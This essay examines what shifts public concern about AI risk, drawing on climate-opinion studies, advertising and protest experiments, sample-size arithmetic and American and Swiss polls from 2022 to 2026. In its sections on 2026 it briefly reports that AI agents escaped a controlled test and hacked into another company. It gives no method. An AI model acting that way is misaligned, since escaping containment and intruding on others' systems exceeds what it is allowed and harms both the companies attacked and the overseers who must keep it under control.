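Climate change has a much longer polling record than AI. Gallup found that 26% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters. Scientists agreed about the evidence throughout, so something else must have moved public opinion.

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to find out what changes Americans' concern about climate change. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a single quarterly measure of concern. They tracked how answers to the same question changed over time and merged those changes, because averaging answers to differently worded questions would have mixed changes in opinion with changes in wording. They then compared the measure with extreme weather,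 the availability of scientific information, media coverage, advocacy for and against climate action, and elite cues, which are signals from politicians and other prominent people about what to think.

Extreme weather made no difference to concern, and scientific information made very little. The researchers concluded that concern depended instead on political mobilisation by elites and advocacy groups. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) extended the data to 2013 and added a path analysis, a statistical model in which one factor can act through another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more unit of elite cues raises coverage by 0.6 units, and one more unit of coverage raises concern by 0.5 points. Elite cues then raise concern by $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ points through coverage, on top of any direct effect. Carmichael and Brulle found that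 media coverage had an important influence on concern, but coverage itself largely depended on elite cues and the economy.

If public concern about AI works the same way, getting a senator to talk about AI risk may raise it more than getting an article into a newspaper. Persuading insiders would then be one way to reach the public, so campaigners would partly avoid having to choose between the two. The finding that advocacy matters is also somewhat encouraging for campaigners. The finding about scientific information is less so, because many AI groups put their effort into explaining the arguments.

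These conclusions rest on nine years of quarterly data, and with only 36 observations it is hard to separate five factors that often rise and fall together. When Carmichael and Brulle added three more years and changed the model, weather did affect concern. The researchers also had to decide which way each influence runs. Politicians may talk about the climate because voters are already worried. If so, researchers who assume the opposite in a path analysis will wrongly attribute the voters' concern to the politicians. The same analysis for AI would be weaker still, since only 15 full quarters have passed since ChatGPT's release.

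### Climate videos in two congressional districts

Advertising is easier to randomise than news because the advertiser chooses where it appears. In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues ran an experiment in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly assigned ZIP codes (American postal areas) to receive or not receive a month of online videos about global warming. The speakers were people Republicans might trust, including a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. After the campaign, the researchers surveyed 800 people who had received the videos, an average of about seven each, and 800 who had not.

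| Republicans who said that global warming... | With videos | Without videos |
|---|---|---|
| is real | 40% | 33% |
| has human causes | 29% | 19% |
| will harm future generations | 41% | 25% |

These differences are surprisingly large for advertisements that people see between other posts, but they are uncertain. The sample after the campaign included 540 Republicans. If about half of them lived in each set of ZIP codes, the 7-point difference in the first row has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The 16-point difference in the last row has a similar margin, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. The true margins are somewhat wider because neighbours tend to resemble each other, although adjusting for people's characteristics can narrow them. The researchers surveyed people only once after the campaign, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

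Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, reanalysed the same data and claimed that the videos had worked very well on some people and backfired on others. They trained one model to predict whether people who got the videos would say that global warming was happening, and another to do the same for people who didn't get them. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect on a given kind of person. Among people who got the videos, belief was 64 points higher in the tenth of the sample with the best predicted response, and 45 points lower in the tenth with the worst, than among people in the same tenth who didn't get them. The first group tended to be younger and not white, and the second to be white and middle-aged.

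These numbers are too large to believe, and the procedure partly explains them. The researchers drew 1,600 people at random from the original 1,600, allowing repeats, and only then split them into training and test sets. About 55% of the people in a typical test set would therefore also have been in the training set, so the models were partly predicting answers they had been trained on. Each tenth of a test set also contained only 32 people.

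A simpler regression in the same paper is more informative. Among white respondents the videos made almost no difference (a fall of 0.8 points, well within the margin of error), while among Black respondents belief was about 22 points higher with the videos. The difference between the groups could be real, but Harinen and colleagues chose to look at ethnicity and age based on their earlier models of the same data, so a chance pattern would have appeared in both analyses. This evidence is too weak to guide the choice of audience for an AI campaign.

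### Small effects in larger tests

A much larger set of experiments found little evidence that advertisements have large effects when shown to the right audience. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch either recent campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates.

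On average, an advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, less than a fifth of the shift that Hoes and Gilardi found after five headlines about extinction. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, as did people in states with and without a close election. A later note, *Errata*, corrects eight figures in the paper but changes none of its conclusions.

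People in these experiments had agreed to watch the advertisements as part of a survey, so the results probably overstate how much the same advertisements affected television viewers. An AI campaign might still have a larger effect than the experiments found, because opinions about AI seem less settled than most Americans' opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump were by 2016.

The advertisements' effects varied about as much as chance would produce in samples of 1,000 or 2,000. Coppock and colleagues also pointed out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a handful of large effects and started to look for what made those advertisements special. The same could easily happen with AI campaigns if groups publicise the one video that tested well and not the others.

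Field experiments on elections support the same conclusion. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised online advertisements that got more than 1.1 million impressions and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The effect was small. People can become more worried about an issue and still vote as they always have, so vote share may miss a rise in concern, but it does not depend on what people choose to tell a researcher.

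The closest parallel to an AI campaign is a trial in Houston before the 2024 presidential election. A machine-learning model identified about 148,000 conservative voters who were likely to distrust the way officials run elections. Thad Kousser and colleagues studied the effect of sending a random half of them online videos, text messages, cable television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the campaign did not increase turnout or general confidence in elections, or change beliefs about how often non-citizens vote, though it may have slightly raised trust in voting by mail.

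The researchers measured trust by surveying about 6,400 of the voters. With half of them in each group, the difference between groups on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the trial could have missed an effect of one or two points. It would have been very unlikely to miss effects as large as those that similar messages had produced in survey experiments.

The Houston result deserves more weight than the climate videos when estimating what an AI campaign would do. Its survey was four times as large, the campaign used many channels at once, as a well-funded AI campaign would, and the messages had already done well in survey experiments, as AI warnings have. However, the Houston voters were chosen because they were sceptical, and they heard the opposite message from politicians they trusted during a heated election. AI divides Americans less neatly by party, so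 an AI campaign might meet less resistance. Even so, an effect found only in survey experiments will probably be smaller in the field, and perhaps too small to measure.

### Protests before and after

Researchers cannot randomly assign a march to half of a country, but they can use a long survey that is already under way when a march takes place. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, did this in Germany with the Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews people throughout the year. Interview dates are set well in advance, independently of the protests, so people interviewed in the two weeks before a protest should resemble those interviewed in the two weeks after it. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups in age, sex, education or the other characteristics they checked.

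The analysis covered 17 protests or pairs of protests between 2016 and 2020, from the global strikes of Fridays for Future to blockades of coal mines. Across 24,535 observations, the share of people with any concern about the consequences of climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. The increase came from people who moved from no concern to some concern. The share who were *very* concerned did not clearly increase.

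The rise of 1.2 points is small compared with the figures from survey experiments, but it is an average over everyone interviewed, including people who never heard about the protest. In a country the size of Germany, it would mean several hundred thousand people. Concern was still higher in the fifth and sixth weeks, although the estimate for the third and fourth was not statistically significant.

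The main weakness of the design is that something else in the same weeks might have changed people's concern. Brehm and Gruhl controlled for unusual weather, federal elections and United Nations climate summits. They also checked whether the protests seemed to affect nine unrelated worries, such as pensions and immigration. Eight of the checks found nothing significant, but concern about crime rose by 1.1 points, almost as much as concern about the climate. The researchers suggested that seeing protesters break the law may have worried people about crime. The result could also be chance, because nine independent checks have a 37% probability of producing at least one false positive at the 5% level. Either way, it is a reason not to treat the 1.2-point rise in climate concern as exact.

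AI protests have been smaller and less publicized than these. Brehm and Gruhl included only protests that appeared on the main evening news of Germany's two leading public broadcasters, one of which reached 11.8 million viewers. Their estimate therefore applies to protests that had already won national attention. The London march of February 2026 drew a few hundred people, and some well-known newspapers reported on it, but that is much less publicity than evening news coverage seen by millions. If AI protests got such coverage, they might have more room to raise concern than the German ones did. The effect in Germany was larger when fewer people were already concerned, and 81% of Germans were concerned about climate change in 2015, before the first protest in the data.

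The German researchers found no sign that blockades backfired. The estimated increases, 1.6 points after confrontational protests and 1.0 after peaceful marches, were too close to tell apart. The researchers warned against assuming the same result in countries with more polarised media.

Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-scale disruptive activism strengthened environmental attitudes in the United Kingdom*, followed 832 people before, during and after Extinction Rebellion's disruption of London in 2019. Environmental attitudes strengthened over the period, but the whole country had lived through the same weeks, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers therefore added an experiment in which 1,441 people saw media reports about the protest. Reports from different outlets moved support for the activists in different directions, and attitudes to activism became more polarised.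 A march may therefore raise concern among readers of one newspaper and irritate readers of another, a difference that a count of press mentions would miss.

One answer to that problem is to test coverage that people are likely to see. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt and a co-author, describes a study that collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years. The researchers picked 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection, and showed them to British adults. The preliminary results were mixed but mainly positive. Random selection prevented the researchers from choosing only flattering articles, but participants in a survey experiment still have to pay attention to what they are shown. A similar study of AI protests would collect *The Spectator*'s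 mocking column on the February march as well as the friendlier reports.

Polls around a protest can also be too small to detect modest changes in opinion. Social Change Lab, a protest research group, commissioned three British polls of about 2,000 people each before, during and after most of a run of disruptive protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. It found no loss of support for climate policies. The margin of error for a change between two polls of that size is about 3 points, so the polls could rule out a collapse in support but couldn't have detected a rise of 1.2 points like the one in Germany.

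### How many people a campaign would have to move

An invented campaign shows how easily a real effect could disappear. Suppose it shows its message to 2.5 million American adults. Of these, 20% notice it, which is 500,000 people. The message changes the answers of 3% of those, or 15,000, and half of them still give the new answer a few months later:

$$2{,}500{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.03 \times 0.5 = 7{,}500$$

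The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so the 7,500 whose minds the campaign has changed make up about 0.003% of them. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, about a thousand times that share. A pollster would have to interview around 35,000 people to expect to find one of the 7,500.

At the same rates, even showing the message to every adult in the country would change only 0.3% of answers, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The campaign would have to get more people to notice the message, for instance by showing it many times, or find one that changes the answers of more than 3% of those who notice it. These rates are guesses, and a real campaign's could be higher. But if a national poll shows concern rising by 5 points in a year, a campaign of this size can't explain it, even if its organisers count 2.5 million people reached.

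A researcher planning a trial has to work out how many people to survey. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. For two groups in which shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ are concerned, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

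If concern is 62% without the campaign and 64% with it, $n$ is about 9,100. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Rise in concern from 62% | Comparable to | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | Republicans' belief that warming is real, after the climate videos | 720 |
| 2 points | The example above | 9,100 |
| 1.2 points | Concern after German climate protests | 25,500 |
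| 0.3 points | The invented campaign, shown to every adult | 410,000 |

Randomising whole towns or ZIP codes raises the required sample size, because people in the same place tend to think alike, so another interview in the same town adds less information than one in a new town. The sample size grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people surveyed in each place and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 50 people per town and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.49, and detecting the 2-point rise takes about 13,600 people per group, spread across about 270 towns. With 200 people per town, it takes about 27,000 per group.

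### What a trial of an AI campaign could look like

Published randomised trials of whole AI-risk campaigns are hard to find, although groups may have tested their advertisements privately. Campaigners mostly have results like those of Wilson's pilot, in which 80% of participants said after a few minutes' reading that they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The Houston trial suggests that such figures may not carry over to a real campaign.

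The larger groups could afford to run a trial. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) randomised an entire $8.9 million digital advertising campaign and measured its effect on turnout. That campaign cost slightly more than the $8 million that the Future of Life Institute said it might spend on *Protect What's Human*. The institute could have left a random set of ZIP codes out of the campaign in each of its five states, at little extra cost beyond the surveys.

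The organisers would pair ZIP codes with similar populations and voting records, then toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the campaign. The other could get unrelated advertisements. Television signals cross ZIP code boundaries, so the trial would work best with online video and post. Some people would still share the videos with friends in the other areas, which would make the campaign's measured effect smaller than its true effect.

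Before the first advertisement runs, a separate research team would recruit a panel of people who agree to answer the same survey several times. The survey should look like an ordinary one about public affairs, with the AI questions among many others, so that people don't connect it with the advertisements. Asking the same people before and after also saves money, because the trial needs fewer of them. If answers in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.7, it needs only about half as many ($1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$). Even then, detecting a 2-point rise would take about 7,000 people per group in towns of the kind described above. Detecting a 4-point rise would take about 1,700 per group, or roughly half as many people as the Houston researchers surveyed. If that smaller trial found no effect, the campaign's true effect was probably less than 4 points.

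The team would also publish its outcome measures and planned analyses in advance. The main outcome might be the share of people who say they are very worried about losing control of AI, measured immediately after the campaign ends and again three months later. An open-ended question about the country's most important problem would test salience. To measure mobilisation, the team could count the messages that residents of each ZIP code send to lawmakers through the campaign's online tool. The team would have to specify any comparison between men and women, or between Republicans and Democrats, from the start. Otherwise, if it found no overall effect, it could keep dividing the sample until some group appeared to respond.

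The researchers should compare everyone in the campaign areas with everyone in the other areas, whether or not they remember the advertisements. Comparing only those who remember with those who don't would undo the benefit of randomisation, because worried people are more likely to notice a warning. If the campaign has little effect, the share who remember it helps show whether it reached too few people or its message failed to change their answers.

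This design can't test the effect of a march or a front-page story, which reach everyone at once. A pollster could instead spread interviews over the whole year, as the German survey does, and compare answers from just before and just after each event. Campaigners could also use King's method by preparing a set of articles or stunts, pairing similar weeks, and flipping a coin to choose which week of each pair gets them. They would have to accept sometimes running them in the worse week for publicity.

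## What polls show from 2022 to 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans some of the same questions about AI since 2021. The answers show whether concern rose after the main bursts of coverage, though they can't show why. There have been four bursts worth checking:

- ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and its spread over the following months;
- the two open statements of spring 2023;
- the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the superintelligence statement, both in the autumn of 2025;
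- the hacking incidents, resignations and calls for a slowdown between July and October 2026.

Polls can reliably track changes in concern only if they ask identical questions. In January 2026, 59% of people in a Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% thought it was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in October found 64% (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). The 12-point rise and 7-point fall between these polls may have nothing to do with any change in opinion, because the pollsters recruited their samples in different ways and worded the question differently. Our World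 in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI are single snapshots, and that comparable figures over many years are rare.

### Pew's question since 2021

The best American poll series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Bursts since the previous survey |
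|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | ChatGPT's release |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | ChatGPT's spread, the two statements |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | The book, the superintelligence statement |

In 2021, Pew gave a short definition before asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so its series of identically worded questions starts in December 2022.

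Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were more concerned rose by 14 points. ChatGPT had been available for about two weeks when the December survey began, and concern had hardly moved. Over the next eight months, ChatGPT reached a mass audience, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter and extinction statement came out. With surveys only at the start and end of this period, nobody can tell how much each event contributed. A survey in late February 2023 would have helped separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the later events.

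Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. It rose 2 points from June 2025 to June 2026, a period that included the publication of the book and the superintelligence statement, but this rise could be noise. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the margin for a change between two surveys of that precision is about 2.5 points. The 2026 survey ended before the incidents of that July, so Pew's series can't yet show their effect.

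Worry could have kept growing even if answers to this question stayed flat. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Fox News polls can detect such a change because they ask how worried people are. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. The poll interviewed 1,001 voters, so the margin of error for the change is a little over 4 points, and the rise is probably real. The events of autumn 2025 may have contributed to it, but much else happened in those two years.

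The national average also combines age groups that moved in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down by age the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
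| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. A group that made up a fifth of Pew's sample would have a margin of error of about 4 points, or 6 for a change between surveys, so neither change is likely to be chance. This pattern is hard to explain by a message everyone heard, such as a front-page warning, because concern fell in the older group over the same years.

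### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

American figures are a poor guide to the rest of the world. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Pew found less concern in many of the 24 other countries where it asked. Surveys that repeat the same question over time are harder to find outside the United States, but one Swiss study covers the period when Pew recorded its jump in concern.

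Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put the same questions to 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, shortlisting a job applicant and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted humans alone to decide, without even advice from AI, rose from 18% to just under 26%.

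The second Swiss survey ran during the same weeks as Pew's 2023 survey, so wariness of AI rose in both countries over roughly the same period. In Switzerland, the share of news articles that mentioned AI tripled with the boom, and by the second survey 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT. One would expect this pattern whether the technology or the coverage caused the change.

Extinction warnings are a less likely cause. Baumann and colleagues told respondents beforehand to think of AI in use today and its obvious further developments, and to ignore "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films, so the survey didn't measure worry about extinction. People became less willing to let existing kinds of AI set an insurance premium, a subject neither of the 2023 statements addressed.

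The change also differed by gender and education. Acceptance fell significantly among women in five of the seven cases, but among men only for loans. People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while people with less education became more critical. About 35% of those who started the first survey dropped out or failed an attention check, compared with 28% in the second, so the two groups who finished may not be quite comparable. Baumann and colleagues weighted both samples to match the population on age, gender, language region, education and politics, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

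### The summer and autumn of 2026

Any effect of warnings and incidents on mass concern should have been easiest to see in the third quarter of 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The leading AI companies also called for AI development to slow down.

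The clearest comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos polling. In a poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The August 2025 poll came before the book, the superintelligence statement, the hacking and the resignations, so together these events left the share roughly unchanged.

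Reuters compared registered voters in the two polls and found almost no change in the share who feared for the future of humankind. Government Technology reported that 58% of respondents had this fear in August 2025, while 20% disagreed. Comparing that 58% with the later poll's 62% gives a rise of 4 points, but this isn't a like-for-like comparison because the 58% is a share of all adults and the 62% is a share of registered voters.

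The August 2025 figures come from a survey of 4,446 randomly recruited adults, with a margin of error of 1.5 points (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). If the October poll included around 1,000 voters, its margin would be about 3 points, and a comparison of the two could easily miss a rise of 2 or 3 points, but not a rise of 10.

Reuters and Ipsos asked a similar question in May 2023, and the Center for AI Safety cited the result, 61%, in its press release. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) describes the 61% as believing that AI could threaten civilisation. Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) adds that the poll covered 4,415 adults between 9 and 15 May, and that 22% disagreed. The wording may have changed by 2025, so this result can't safely be treated as part of the trend. If the question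 was the same, agreement fell by 3 points over the next two years. Either way, a majority already held this view before the extinction statement came out.

A separate Reuters/Ipsos question moved slightly in the other direction. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a poll ending on 20 September 2026, 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, a far larger audience than any campaign described so far has reached.

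The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin for the change is 4.2 points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. Suppose that the news turned 5 in every 100 people who followed it from neutral to negative. The national figure would rise by

$$0.69 \times 5 \approx 3.5$$

points, which is about what Reuters and Ipsos found and too little to tell from chance. Even a true rise of 7 points would mean that the news had turned only about 10 in every 100 of its followers. So the poll is compatible with the modest effects in survey experiments, and it makes a mass conversion in those weeks very unlikely.

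This comparison supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. The question asks about AI's impact now, and people can fear what AI will do in ten years while thinking it has done little harm so far. The August reading also came after the news of the hacking, so the comparison mostly covers the resignation and the slowdown calls. On the other hand, half of the respondents in September were unsure or gave no answer, so many people could still have changed their answers.

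Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after the summer. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In September the figures were 53% and 34%, which *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) calls "little changed". The March poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone. If the September sample was similar in size, the margin of error for a change between the two polls would be about 4 points. Like the question on society, this one could miss fear of a distant catastrophe.

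The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) contradicts the polls that found little change in concern. In YouGov's poll, taken on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The results may differ partly because the pollsters asked different questions. The answer "very serious" measures intensity, as Fox News's question does, and intensity can rise while the number of people on each side stays the same. YouGov also draws its samples from a panel of volunteers, who may follow the news more closely than other people.

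Later surveys might still find a delayed effect. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys on 16 November, the newest of which had finished on 13 October. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. A third round, or Pew's next survey, would give a fairly clean comparison.

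### How wording changes the level

The trends are mostly flat, but the levels vary widely, so campaigners and their critics can both find figures that support them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published in *The Argument*, a magazine that commissions its own polls, reported that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI.

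| What people said | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction because of AI is likely | Voters, May–June 2026 (Jain) | 27% |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | Adults, October 2026 (ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos) | 33% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | Adults, March 2026 (YouGov) | 41% |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Voters, October 2026 (Reuters/Ipsos) | 62% |
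| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Adults, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% |

These answers are consistent with each other. Suppose Dana, the nurse from the first section, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She would agree that AI *could* risk the future of humankind, and she might well be somewhat concerned. She wouldn't call extinction likely, and probably wouldn't call the risk high. Each question in effect measures how many people's estimates exceed some threshold, and the threshold for "could potentially" is very low.

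This also matters for measuring a campaign's effect. If a campaign raised Dana's estimate from 5% to 15%, her answers to all five questions might stay the same, while someone who went from 0% to 2% might switch sides on the Reuters/Ipsos question. So a campaign can seem to succeed or fail depending on how many people are near the threshold of the pollster's question.

The answer options also affect the results. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who are very concerned with the 35% who are somewhat concerned, and reporting only the first group would give nearly the same number as ABC News. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In the ABC News poll, almost everyone picked a side, with 42% calling AI good for society and 57% calling it bad. Roser found that more people were negative about AI than positive in all five surveys, so the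 wording changes the size of the majority more than its direction.

Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join may produce very inaccurate results. In one such open panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel. Figures for rare or extreme beliefs about AI need to be checked for the same error, since a few people who click without reading can add several percentage points.

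Even the dangers people rank highest depend on the options pollsters offer. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. In September, after months of news about AI agents that had escaped their tests, Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans (52%) than agents (33%).

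### Campaigns and the volume of news

In the polls, concern about AI jumped in the first half of 2023, and some kinds of worry have kept growing since, especially among young people and about jobs. The possible causes of these changes would produce different patterns in the polls.

If campaigns were the main cause, concern should rise after their biggest moments, especially on questions about extinction, which the campaigns emphasise. The timing fits in spring 2023, but in Switzerland people also turned against ordinary uses of AI. In the United States, neither Pew's question nor Reuters and Ipsos's showed a visible effect from the events of autumn 2025. These results don't rule out an effect, because none of these polls could detect a change as small as the invented campaign's 0.3%. The most encouraging figure for campaigners is still the Existential Risk Observatory's rise from 7% to 34%,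 but it measures whether AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction, which can change without people becoming more worried.

If public concern depends on the volume of news, it should rise when coverage increases and ease when coverage drops. The Swiss results fit this pattern, since acceptance fell as coverage tripled. But American concern then stayed within 2 points for three years, which is strange if people respond to the amount of AI news each month. The results fit better if repeated coverage has less effect. On this account, the first wave of coverage in 2023 told people something new, and later waves mostly reached people who had already heard it and made up their minds. The small group of newcomers at the Harvard lecture would also fit this account, because they raised their estimates more than the well-informed did.

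### Incidents and trigger events

Real incidents should cause a sudden rise in concern just after they become public, mainly about hacking and loss of control. Quinnipiac's March and September polls show no such rise, and neither does the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control. In the ABC News poll, 73% see a high risk of hacking, which would be consistent with such a rise, but there is no earlier reading to show whether the share was lower in June.

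Some supporters of AI protests expect incidents to matter more than this, because of Europe's experience with genetically modified (GM) crops. In the early 1990s few Europeans cared about GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece, and in 1999 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops for several years. These supporters argue that trigger events set off the change, mainly the mad cow disease crisis in 1996 and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997. Neither involved GM crops, but they made people uneasy about food and biotechnology just as the crops arrived. Activists were already organised and could turn the unease into opposition, while newspapers became more hostile and probably amplified it.

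Applied to AI, the argument predicts a long period of little change, then a rise of ten points or more within a couple of years of a shocking event. Polls couldn't detect the effect of campaigns before then, because their work would raise concern only once the event happened. Pew's series shows the long flat period, but the rise had not appeared by October 2026, even though the incidents involved AI directly, whereas mad cow disease affected opinion through a loose association.

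It is too early to reject the argument on that basis, because European opinion took about three years to shift and the October polls came three months after the first incident. There are two better reasons to doubt it. British opposition to GM crops started at 33%, so it had more room to grow than a worry that 62% of American voters already share. European campaigners also had an easy first request to make, because people can avoid GM food by buying something else, whereas few people can do much about an AI agent hacking a company. In the polling record, the spread of ChatGPT most resembles a trigger, as it coincided with a 14-point rise in eight months.

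### Company leaders and politicians

Warnings from the people who build AI should have their largest effect in September 2026, among those who heard them. The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll fits that timing but is too small to be sure of. The prediction is also complicated by low trust, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of them may have dismissed the warnings as publicity, while others may have reasoned that the danger must be serious if even AI leaders admit it. A national poll can't separate the two reactions.

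Politicians also responded to the warnings, and President Trump called them a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. If people take their cues from politicians, as Carmichael and Brulle found for climate change, Democrats' and Republicans' views should diverge, and there is some sign that they have. Democrats' worry rose by 10 points in the two years before Fox News's poll of December 2025, compared with 7 points among all voters. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In the ABC News poll that October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that the gap grew from 7 points to 16 over the summer. But a large partisan gap would matter to campaigners, who have so far benefited from AI dividing the parties less than most issues do.

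### Data centres and personal use

People can dislike AI because of data centres without having any view about its future. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to the ABC News poll, and opposition is higher when the site is in their own community. In a poll cited by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% for job loss. If data centres were driving general concern about AI, it should be highest near the sites and should have grown with the building boom. National polls include too few people near any one site to test whether concern is higher there. The boom can't explain the jump in concern in 2023, which came before local disputes over data centres had become prominent. But some of the 57% who now call AI bad for society may be thinking about their electricity bills, and their answers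 wouldn't show that a campaign against superintelligence had persuaded them.

Using chatbots could lower concern among people who find them helpful and raise it among people who see them make things up. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports from Pew's data that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited went from 51% to 52%. If use had a strong effect in one direction, concern should have changed more than that. The growth in use is slightly uncertain because Pew changed the question in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). It had previously asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot.

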